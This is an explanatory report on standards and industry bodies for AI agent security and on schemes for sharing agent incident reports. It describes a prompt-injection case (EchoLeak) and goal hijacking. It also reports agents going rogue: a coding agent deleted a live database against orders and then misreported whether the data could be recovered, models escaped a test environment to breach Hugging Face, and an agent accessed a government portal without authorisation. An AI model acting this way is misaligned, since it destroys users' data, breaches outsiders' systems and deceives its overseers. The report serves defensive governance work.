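The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit with company and individual members, maintains OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. In October 2025 it published a white paper on identity management for agents. The paper concluded that existing standards work fairly well when an agent uses tools within a single organisation, but less well when it crosses into other organisations, runs for a long time without its user or hands part of its task to another agent. It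 also recommended that agents act visibly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. Logs would then show both the agent and the user, which would help with the problem of agents working under employees' logins.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. MCP's optional permission check builds on it. The IETF has no members. People take part as individuals, usually on their employer's time, and agree on texts by "rough consensus" without formal votes. By 2025 engineers had submitted several drafts on how an agent could obtain permissions from a user and pass them on. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. If a supplier advertises support for an "IETF draft", a company may want to check whether an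 IETF working group has adopted it.

### OWASP's list for agents

The best-known security guidance document is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP's GenAI Security Project published in December 2025. Anyone can contribute for free, and companies sponsor the project at gold or silver level. The project claims more than 30,000 members (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), but this is its LinkedIn membership, so most of them have probably never reviewed a draft.

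A core team of volunteers, many of them employees of security companies, led the work on the list. The work took more than a year and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, according to OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025). The team built on a catalogue of agentic threats from February 2025, published an early draft and collected comments. A review board then evaluated the list. Its members included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. A company's own guidance usually gets much less outside scrutiny. But OWASP has no equivalent of ISO's rule that two-thirds of voting members must approve, so the core team has more freedom to decide what goes in.

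The choice of entries seems to rest mainly on expert judgement, with incidents as illustrations. The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), call the risks "lived experience" in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and name an example for six of the ten entries. Some of these examples were weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated, not attacks with known victims. Such weaknesses are a sensible basis for an early list, since a company would rather hear about a weakness before somebody exploits it. But it means a company shouldn't read the order of the entries as a measure of how often each problem occurs.

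OWASP has since tried to do better with its older list, which covers language-model applications in general. For the 2026 edition, published in September, the project compared its experts' ranking with thousands of incidents. "Excessive agency", giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires, came third. Michael Bargury, a member of the agentic review board, said expert opinion and the incident record agreed most clearly on this risk. Incident data has its own bias, though, because it contains only failures that somebody noticed and recorded.

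#### Agent goal hijack

The first entry on the agentic list, ASI01, is "agent goal hijack". Microsoft, whose staff contributed to the list, explains it as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers disclosed in June 2025. They showed that an outsider's e-mail could make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said it had affected no customers.

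An agent whose goal has changed may take a series of steps towards the new one, each of which can look like normal work. OWASP therefore recommends that, besides filtering, companies treat any text from outside as untrusted, give the agent few permissions and require a person's approval for actions with serious consequences. The last two measures limit the damage even when the filter fails.

#### Rogue agents

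The tenth entry, ASI10, covers "rogue agents", which depart from their intended purpose or authorised scope. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors associate them with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is from July 2025, when a coding agent offered by the company Replit deleted a user's live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent then gave him false information about whether he could recover the data.

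No attacker caused the agent to go wrong, so the remedies for this entry are to notice the problem and stop the agent. A company should keep logs that the agent can't alter, compare its behaviour with what its task requires, isolate it from systems it doesn't need, and be able to revoke its credentials quickly. These measures all depend on a written description of normal behaviour, which is difficult to produce for an agent that handles many different tasks.

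OWASP's definition of a rogue agent also includes agents that an attacker has compromised, so it covers more than the agent-caused failures in the US practices of October 2026. A company that sorts its incidents by OWASP's list therefore could not simply copy the results into a report to the government.

#### From a list of risks to controls

Some other entries concern the protocols directly. In the entry on supply-chain vulnerabilities, Sotiropoulos and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison components an agent picks up through MCP or A2A while it is running. A conventional supplier check happens before purchase, so it would miss a component the agent found later.

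In September 2026 OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification. OWASP says the standard will extend its guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement". Runtime controls act while an agent is working, for instance by blocking a request before it reaches a tool. If companies adopt the standard widely, it could add some of the restraints that MCP leaves out.

Much of the praise for OWASP's work comes from companies that sell agent security, including several sponsors, and they gain when customers take these risks seriously. The risks can still be real, and competing vendors may catch one another's exaggerations. But a list written largely by security specialists will probably give more space to attackers than to ordinary mistakes. Only one of the ten agentic entries is about "rogue" behaviour, though cascading failures and misplaced trust in an agent can also occur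 without an attacker.

### The Coalition for Secure AI and the Cloud Security Alliance

Google and other technology companies started the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024 under OASIS, a software standards consortium. The founding sponsors included Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Sponsors fund the coalition and sit on its governing board. A technical committee supervises the work, and outsiders can contribute to the drafts in public.

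CoSAI has a workstream on secure design for agents. In July 2025 it published principles under which agents should remain under human control, operate within firm limits and leave records people can verify. Few people would disagree with these principles, so they are more useful as a checklist for a design meeting than as requirements an auditor could test. CoSAI has also published more technical guidance on securing MCP, which should be more useful to engineers.

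The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit that companies fund through membership fees, though individual volunteers write much of its guidance. In 2025 it published MAESTRO, a framework for working out what could go wrong in a system of agents. The analyst divides the system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the surrounding ecosystem of agents and users, looks for threats in each layer, and considers how a failure in one layer could spread to another. An analyst who looked only at the model might miss a stolen login that becomes dangerous once a second agent accepts it.

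CSA's AI Controls Matrix, also from 2025, turns risks into 243 control objectives that a company can assess itself against. It covers AI systems generally, so an agent's owner has to decide which objectives matter most. CSA benefits from its long experience with cloud suppliers, because many companies already use its questionnaires when they buy software.

The same people often work in several of these groups. Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services, for example, sat on OWASP's review board and was also a leader at CoSAI. The overlap helps the groups avoid contradicting each other, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

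### Testing reliability: MLCommons

MLCommons is a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. It also runs AILuminate, a benchmark (standard test) of chatbot safety. In May 2025 it held a summit on agents with partners that included the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and France's national metrology laboratory, LNE.

MLCommons (2025) asked participants from 34 organisations what evaluations they would need to see if they had to approve the launch of an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. A benchmark built for this purpose would look different from most existing ones. According to MLCommons, developers and researchers usually design benchmarks to study or improve what models can do, and such tests are unreliable guides to whether a system is ready for real use.

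MLCommons has drafted a "maturity ladder" for AI agents. At the lowest level, R0 or "research grade", a system may be capable of solving the task. At the next level, R1 or "capable", it must "be correct in usual circumstances", according to the version released in December 2025 (MLCommons, 2025). The ladder also includes "bounded" agents, which roughly means agents that stay within set limits. Each level adds principles to the benchmark, so an agent can't reach a high level just by solving harder problems.

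For the refund agent, R1 might mean that it pays the right amount to a customer with a valid claim. A company would also want to know whether the agent refuses an invalid claim, stops at its spending limit and does the same thing the next time. In Princeton University's independent *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, recent models break rules less often than earlier ones, but incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common type of violation. The tracker also shows that larger models can vary more from one run to the next, because they have more ways of solving a problem.

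The Princeton team measured better safety and predictability after it removed tasks with grading errors. This is a warning for MLCommons, because a faulty test can make a reliable agent look unreliable, and presumably can also make an unreliable one look reliable.

MLCommons (2026) described its version 0.1 as a way to gather feedback and planned to begin with systems close to real use. In February 2026 the ladder was still a proposal for how to measure agents. MLCommons keeps some of AILuminate's questions secret so that developers can't train a model on the whole test. Doing the same for agents would make the grades more credible than a developer's own results.

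### Certifying agents: AIUC-1

Companies can now certify their AI agents against AIUC-1, a standard that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey, the Center for AI Safety and METR, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

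For AIUC-1 certification, an auditor examines the company's policies, processes and controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The British standards body BSI offers the audit in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, says that the auditor reviews the live product's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. That goes well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which doesn't test any particular agent.

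UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, obtained a certificate in March 2026. According to stateofai.pages.dev, an unsigned website and so a weak source, the audit covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios across three UiPath products, and a certificate lasts 12 months but requires new technical tests every three months to stay valid. Frequent retests make sense because a supplier can change the model behind an agent at any time. A buyer should still ask which version of the product the testers examined, and whether they tested long tasks as well as hostile prompts, since an agent that resists attacks could delete a database by mistake.

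According to the same website, AIUC added controls in early 2026 for MCP security, outside suppliers, and agents' identity and permissions. MCP leaves decisions about these matters to each company, so an AIUC-1 audit could check how a company has made them.

The main objection to AIUC-1 concerns its governance. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a website for software architects, cautions that it is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells insurance based on the standard. Separate organisations have these roles for ISO/IEC 42001.

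| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the text** | National standards bodies | AIUC, with outside advice |
| **Who accredits auditors** | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB in the United States | AIUC |
| **Who audits** | Accredited firms such as Schellman | Accredited firms such as Schellman |
| **What the audit covers** | How a company manages its AI work | A particular agent and the controls around it |

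An insurer pays when an insured agent causes a loss, so AIUC has a financial reason to keep the tests demanding. But a young company also needs customers, and it may not want to fail too many of them. One safeguard is that an auditor may not also help the client prepare, according to a listing for a certification consultant on AWS Marketplace. AIUC-1 had only one accredited auditor in February 2026, according to the same listing. Others have since entered the market, and competition should make audits cheaper, though companies might also shop around for a lenient auditor.

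AIUC consults widely. Fieldguide (2026), a software company that announced its own certificate in May, names Stanford, MIT, the security research organisation MITRE and CSA among those who helped to develop the standard. The auditing firm Schellman refers to a consortium of more than 60 security leaders, Mindgard to over 100 and Sensiba to more than 250. The group has probably grown, but these numbers don't measure how much power the advisers have. All three companies also sell security or audit services, so they are not neutral sources.

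### The developers' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, Meserole (2026) listed six members, the founders plus Amazon and Meta. The Forum is a non-profit that its industry members support. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, but others, such as a bank or retailer that uses agents, can read what the Forum publishes.

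The Frontier Model Forum's reports mostly describe what its members already do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* sets out how developers test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or show some kinds of autonomous behaviour. They can compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe, check whether it removes a specific obstacle to causing harm, or simulate much of a dangerous scenario. Simulation gives the most direct evidence but takes the most work, so a developer may use it only when the simpler methods can't rule out a risk.

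The report helps judge how powerful a model is, but it doesn't cover testing safeguards or monitoring products after release, and a company that deploys an agent needs to do both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is more relevant to such a company. It recommends testing whole systems as well as models, under both normal use and deliberate attack. For an agent, the whole system includes its tools and permissions.

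The Frontier Model Forum has also published a brief on agent security, in which it describes security as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share, and warns of trade-offs with convenience. An agent that asks for approval at every step is safer in theory, but users may start to click "yes" without reading. Shared responsibility is a fair description of how agents work, but it also suits developers because it leaves part of the blame with their customers.

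#### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. It followed about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum needed procedures to protect trade secrets and to comply with antitrust law, which can apply when competitors exchange information.

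The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that members may share: vulnerabilities, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill in cyberattacks or "model autonomy". An agent that takes harmful actions when no attacker is involved doesn't fit neatly into any of these. A member could report it under model autonomy, but that category covers what a model can do, and an agent can exceed its task without any new ability.

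In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had used the arrangement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* states that the sharing supported the companies' efforts to make their systems safer, but it gives no figures or examples of a prevented incident. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but it means outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own assessment.

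The full agreement is not public either. In the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant complained that this made it impossible to tell whether or how anyone would enforce it. The same participant thought a private channel could be valuable because companies might share safety research with each other that their lawyers would never let them publish. Both points seem right.

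The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Its May 2026 issue brief also described voluntary briefings in which a developer might give governments early findings from its internal testing. The Forum called for clearer protections for those who share information, and suggested learning from cybersecurity, where sharing threat information is a more mature practice.

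### Bodies that vendors start

In August 2026 Trust3 AI (2026), a company that sells security software for agents, announced the AI Trust and Security Consortium. The consortium limited its founding group to 50 senior people responsible for security, technology or privacy at large organisations. They are supposed to write model designs and controls together, and to tell each other in confidence about incidents, near misses and their suppliers' performance.

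There seems to be demand for this. One founding member, Maggie Amato, a former security leader at Salesforce and Dell, said she wanted to know "what actually broke at a company my size". Public guidance rarely contains that kind of detail, and a small group that has promised confidentiality might provide it.

Trust3 AI calls the consortium independent and says that its members will set its charter. But applications go through Trust3 AI's form, and the company's chief executive promoted the launch. Members might hesitate to describe bad experiences with Trust3 AI's product there. The launch announcement included no finished standard and no explanation of who pays for the consortium or whether Trust3 AI can see what members share. A company considering joining should ask for those answers in writing.

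A vendor's involvement at the start is not a reason to reject a standard. MCP also began inside one company, but Anthropic published the specification, competitors adopted it, and a foundation with hundreds of members now hosts it. Outsiders can read MCP, propose changes, and build their own version if they dislike its direction. Members of a closed group of 50 would have to take much more on trust.

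## How can taking part warn a company of a risk early?

A company that takes part in standards work may read drafts before publication, hear what worries other companies, learn of failures that happened elsewhere, and get names and tests that help it recognise the same failures in its own agents. Learning of failures elsewhere could help the most, because a single company may not see a rare type of failure until it suffers a serious case. It also requires the most from participants, and as of November 2026 no exchange for agent incidents open to ordinary companies seemed to be running.

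### Seeing drafts before publication

OWASP's list for agents took more than a year to write, so contributors could start working on a problem months before companies that waited for the final version. At ISO or IEC, an expert in the working group might see a requirement two or three years before it is published.

This head start is limited because committees usually write about a risk after a researcher has demonstrated it or an agent has caused trouble. A company that reads the drafts learns of the risk before other companies do, but not necessarily before it causes harm. Drafts also change, and a company that rebuilds its controls around every draft will waste some of the effort. Reading drafts early probably helps most with requirements that take a long time to implement, such as new credentials for every agent.

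### Hearing what peers and suppliers fear

Companies also share their concerns when they comment on drafts and consultations. Two industry coalitions answered NIST's request for information on agent security, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, summarised their comments. The Better Identity Coalition pointed out that most bot-detection systems are built to block automated visitors, not to check whether a customer has authorised an agent. An online shop that read this could test whether its filter turns away customers' agents or lets impostors through. The Cybersecurity Coalition warned that a company can't manage an agent without knowing its permissions, its connections and how it could reach other systems.

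Companies write such comments partly to influence policy, and they rarely describe their own products' failures in them. People may be franker in a meeting. In a press release from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), J.R. Rao of IBM said that more than forty organisations, "including direct competitors", were working together in the coalition. So rivals will at least discuss threats with each other, though it is much easier to describe a threat in general than to admit that it has already cost the company money.

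### Pooling rare failures

Companies that pool incident reports can learn of a rare failure sooner than most of them would alone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each company has a 1% chance of seeing a certain agent failure in a given year. A group of 100 companies would then see it once a year on average. A company that sees the failure but has only its own records can't tell whether it was a freak event or a common weakness.

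Now suppose 200 companies report every case to a shared pool. They can expect two cases a year. The chance that all 200 avoid the failure is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one report is about 87%. The chance of at least two reports, which is roughly what an analyst needs to suspect a pattern, is about 60%.

If the companies report only one case in ten, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18%, and the chance of two or more to about 2%. The average wait for the first report rises from six months to five years.

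| Invented example | Expected reports a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 0.01 | 1% | Almost none |
| 200 companies, full reporting | 2 | 87% | 60% |
| 200 companies, 10% reporting | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 companies, 10% reporting of near misses that are ten times as common | 2 | 87% | 60% |

When few failures are reported, a year without reports is also weak evidence that a failure is rare. If companies reported every failure, a year with no reports would be a reason to think the failure is rarer than once per 100 company-years. If they reported only 10% of failures, the pool would have no reports in about 82% of years even if the failure did happen at that rate.

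The last row shows why near misses matter. If ten near misses happen for every real incident, a pool that receives reports of only a tenth of them still gets as many warnings as one that receives reports of every incident. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that tested a boundary and failed. Companies can only report the near misses they notice, and a blocked request in a log is easy to overlook.

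#### Why independence and honesty matter

The calculation assumes that companies fail independently. In practice, many companies rent agents built on the same few models. Suppose the 200 companies fall into ten groups of 20, and each group uses a single agent, which fails for all 20 companies at once after a bad update. The pool still averages two cases a year, but they come in bursts of 20. The chance of any report in a given year drops to about 10%, and when the first report arrives, the other 19 companies in the group have already had the same failure.

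However, similarity between companies can also help, because a report from a company with the same agent is much more relevant than one from a company with a different agent. Early warning works best when companies have similar agents but meet the triggering situation at different times.

The calculation also assumes that the reported cases are typical. Companies probably find it easier to report small failures they handled well than failures that might lead to a lawsuit. A pool with this bias could receive plenty of reports and still give its members a false sense of safety.

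### Names that let people count

Pooling reports doesn't work if companies describe the same failure differently. If one company files a failure under "excessive permissions" and another files the same failure under "data leak", an analyst who counts reports by category will see two unrelated events.

For ordinary software, vulnerability databases solve this problem. A database gives each flaw an identifier and lists the products and versions that contain it. A company can check whether it uses an affected version and install the supplier's patch.

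Agent failures fit this system badly. Krell argues that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there is often nothing to patch and no flaw to assign a number to, because the failure lies in the agent's behaviour and may not happen again under the same conditions. The cause may also be a combination of the model, its tools, its permissions and the task. Another company could run the same model for years without trouble if its agent has no password to misuse.

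Some weaknesses of agents can be recorded as flaws in a particular product. EchoLeak, for example, was in Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft could fix it. But a useful record of a failure of behaviour has to describe what the agent was supposed to do, what it had access to, what obstacle it met and what it did next.

Shared categories can help people find similar records. CoSAI has sorted threats to MCP into types such as identity misuse, tampering with the context a model receives, and supply-chain compromise. These are mainly categories of attack and don't suit agent-caused failures. Analysts will soon collect many cases under a broad category such as "unauthorised action", but they won't be able to tell from the total which control to change.

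### Sharing tests

A company can use a test to share the lesson of an incident without revealing whose incident it was. Suppose an agent finds a forgotten password and uses it to finish its task. The agent's owner could recreate the situation with a fake password in an isolated environment and give this test to other companies. They would learn how their own agents behave, which is more useful than reading about another company's agent.

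An agent may behave differently each time it is tested. If an agent misuses the password in 5% of runs (another invented figure), a company that runs the test ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With sixty runs, that chance falls to about 5%. A shared test should therefore come with a recommended number of runs.

The Cybersecurity Coalition told NIST that when testers attack companies' AI systems, failures often appear within minutes. If so, many companies could learn a lot from any serious test, and shared tests would mainly help them find failures their own staff wouldn't think of.

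### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed proposal for pooling reports of agent incidents is the Open Secure AI Alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia and 36 other organisations founded the alliance in July 2026, days after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The alliance started without a published charter, governing board or delivery schedule, according to The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Forms 37-Member Open Secure AI Alliance and Open-Sources NOOA Framework* (2026). The Linux Foundation now runs the alliance.

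On 4 August, contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members published a draft of SAFE for comment. The draft would require members to report an incident if an AI system enters or exploits an outsider's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. Members would also have to report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would have to report an incident even if the agent had treated a real system as a simulation.

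The draft sets these deadlines, some of which come from Cybersecurity Dive's account:

- **As soon as possible:** notify the organisations affected.
- **72 hours:** notify customers of a credible exposure of their data.
- **Four business days:** send SAFE a confidential report.
- **30 days:** publish preliminary facts, where security, the law and the investigation allow.
- **90 days:** report on progress with repairs.

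According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls, and might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and model configurations. The proposal emphasises learning over blame and applies the same process to open and proprietary systems. It calls for independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings, and would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". It is less clear who would hold the reports, and a member hesitant to share them may care more about that than about who sits on the board.

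In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, and notified the government on 10 September by e-mail to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. A four-day reporting deadline would have removed most of the delay between discovery and notification, but discovering the breach sooner would have required better monitoring.

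OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, admitted that the company should have been much faster, and said that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to hear immediately. SAFE's schedule sensibly accommodates both with a quick confidential report and a fuller one later.

#### Does SAFE operate?

SAFE doesn't appear to have started. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments, and there has been no public sign since that it accepts reports.

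The alliance has grown to more than 100 members, and hundreds of applicants were waiting for approval in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. Companies that rent these developers' agents could report what happens in their own systems. However, many of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during training or testing, when only the developer could see them at first.

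Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there was "very little pushback" to the proposal. That is encouraging, but a company can easily support a draft that doesn't yet oblige it to report anything. Nvidia also has a political motive, as its head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said the company was trying to get ahead of the debate about new AI laws. The exchange could still be useful, but its members may be tempted to think that setting it up is enough.

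### What aviation reporting shows

SAFE is modeled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of safety problems. Its history illustrates the argument for pooling reports. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning those at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA flight on the same approach hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

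The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports in 1976. It removes details that could identify the people involved, and the FAA generally waives penalties for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

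NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so people trust the system enough to use it. The number of reports doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't establish how often a problem occurs. The system is good at revealing that a hazard exists, which is what a company needs for early warning, but it can't supply the failure rate in the pooling calculation.

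SAFE differs from its model in important ways. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software around an agent, which can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But flight recorders serve accident investigations, while NASA's system relies on people's written reports. Full logs are better evidence than memory, so they would also be more useful to a plaintiff. An unsigned article, TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, points out that SAFE has neither aviation's independent holder of the data nor its waiver of penalties. A pilot also risks mainly a fine or a suspended licence, whereas a company could face claims from everyone its agent harmed.

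In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Stanford researchers Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a similar approach to AI, drawing on adverse event reporting in healthcare and transport. They reason that testing before release can't find every risk of advanced models, because many risks depend on context and may only appear after release. This is a good reason to collect reports, but it doesn't show whether companies would send them.

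### What cyber threat sharing shows

Many industries also have centres for sharing information about cyberattacks. American banks set up one of the earliest in 1999. A member that is attacked might send the centre the address of the attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and other members can block it within minutes. This works because these are the same everywhere. An agent that oversteps its task leaves no such fingerprint, so a centre for agent risks would have to share descriptions of the behaviour and tests for it, which take longer to write and use.

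The evidence on how well cyber sharing works is mixed. The US government runs an automated service for exchanging threat indicators with companies. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor had stopped sharing. The legal protections for companies were in force throughout that period, so they clearly aren't enough by themselves. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office called for officials to measure the results of threat sharing, which suggests that they had mostly been counting activity. These findings don't prove that the sector centres fail, but a large membership is a poor guide to whether anyone has received a useful warning.

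### Obstacles and the protections on offer

#### Liability

A company that describes its agent's mistake may create evidence for a lawsuit or an enforcement action. SAFE offers no safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect members who report. The alliance hopes that the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information will persuade companies to take part anyway.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has supported that habit by protecting companies from some liability when they share information about threats and defences. It also limits how regulators can use what they receive, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress later extended it to 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has voted to extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked congressional leaders to keep that extension in the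 final defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. DiMolfetta's (2026) *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* reports that banks and utilities are among the industries that want the extension.

A renewed Act would help most with failures caused by attackers. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, the report may not contain a "cyber threat indicator". The House bill would add a definition of AI, but a company should ask a lawyer before relying on the Act for this kind of report.

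Australia is considering a protection that might suit agents better. In October 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict when the authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosures in enforcement against it. A government review of the health portal breach also recommended exploring similar protections for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted that recommendation, but its November plan for mandatory AI safety rules doesn't mention the protections, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Limited use is weaker than immunity because the authorities could presumably still act on evidence they found elsewhere, which seems fair to the victims.

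#### Confidentiality

An agent's logs may contain customers' data, passwords and trade secrets. A company may also fear that a report to a government agency, including a voluntary report to NIST, will become public through a freedom-of-information request. The 2015 Act restricts such disclosure of the information it covers, and SAFE proposes to keep initial reports confidential.

Incident reports are harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake on a given approach, but perhaps only five companies could have run a given test of a frontier model. An exchange could publish only the general pattern or a test based on it, but engineers would lose some of the detail they need. OpenAI lets the organisations affected by the incidents in its review decide whether to be named, which protects the victims but not a company that reports its own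 failure.

#### Competition

The Frontier Model Forum has its own procedures for complying with antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 includes antitrust protections for sharing cyber threat information. These protections would be among those affected if the Act expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's report of the same name.

Even where sharing is legal, a company may decide against it because the company that reports a failure bears the burden and embarrassment, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Weatherford acknowledged that market pressures will lead some members to ask whether sharing is best for their company. Giving detailed findings only to members that contribute would partly solve this, but it would also encourage trivial reports and leave out small companies that have had no incidents. SAFE instead relies on a common duty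 to report, which would be fairer if members complied.

### What a company can learn without joining

Much of the early warning available from standards work is free. Membership matters most for confidential incidents and frank conversation.

| Kind of warning | Available to anyone | Usually only for participants |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Drafts from OWASP, CoSAI and the IETF, and NIST's public drafts | ISO and IEC working drafts |
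| Peers' and suppliers' worries | Published responses to consultations | Private discussion of failures and suppliers |
| Incidents and near misses | Public accounts, sometimes months late | Confidential reports |
| Names | Published lists and categories | A say in which names the group adopts |
| Tests | Published tests | Tests that a group shares privately |

Governments also publish analysis that a company might otherwise seek from a committee. In August 2026 Australia released a study by the Gradient Institute on what can go wrong when agents from different organisations interact. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) maps selected risks, the controls for them and who can apply each one. A company whose purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' agents could use it without joining a committee.

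Some members also publish what they know. In *Building AI security in the open* (2026), the software company GitLab announced that it had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance to share its work and learn from others. It had already published the attack paths that apply to its own agents and the controls for each environment, so customers and competitors outside the alliance can also read about those risks.

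## How does a company use this work, and when is joining worth the cost?

A company can turn published guidance into controls by listing what its agent is allowed to do, matching each permission to known risks, and giving every risk an owner, a control and a test. Most of the guidance is free, so a small company that only uses agents will usually get better value from reading it and occasionally commenting on a draft than from joining a standards body. Joining makes more sense for companies that sell agents, make many payments, or could suffer a rare but very large loss.

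A hypothetical wholesaler with 80 employees rents an agent that reads emailed invoices, compares them with purchase orders and prepares payments, which go out in a daily batch. The company makes 3,000 payments a month, averaging $4,000 each. All figures about this company are invented.

### Two guides for companies that deploy agents

Singapore's guide is the easier place to start. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or rent them. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), has four parts. A company should first assess the risks and limit what the agent can do. Second, it should assign responsibility to specific people and decide which actions need their approval. Third, it should build and test technical controls, and fourth, inform and train the agent's users. The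 framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

Berkeley's 67-page *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (Madkour, Newman et al., February 2026) builds on NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. According to PPC Land, it recommends that a company buying an agent put agent-specific safeguards in the contract and require the supplier to disclose the agent's level of autonomy. It also recommends that the company set up automatic alerts for malfunctions and near misses, keep a manual way to shut the agent down, and add incidents to public databases.

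Some of the Berkeley advice, such as removing information about weapons from training data, is for developers, and the wholesaler can ignore it. The researchers also admit that many methods for measuring agents' risks are immature, and that managing these risks takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI. A company of 80 people can't do everything in the document, so it has to choose the parts that fit its agent.

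### Recording what the agent can do

The wholesaler's IT manager starts with the agent's permissions. The agent can read the invoice mailbox and the purchase orders, edit supplier records (including bank details) and create payments. She checks the permissions on its login as well as the vendor's brochure, and finds that the agent can also delete supplier records. Nobody needs it to do that, so she removes the permission before the risk analysis begins.

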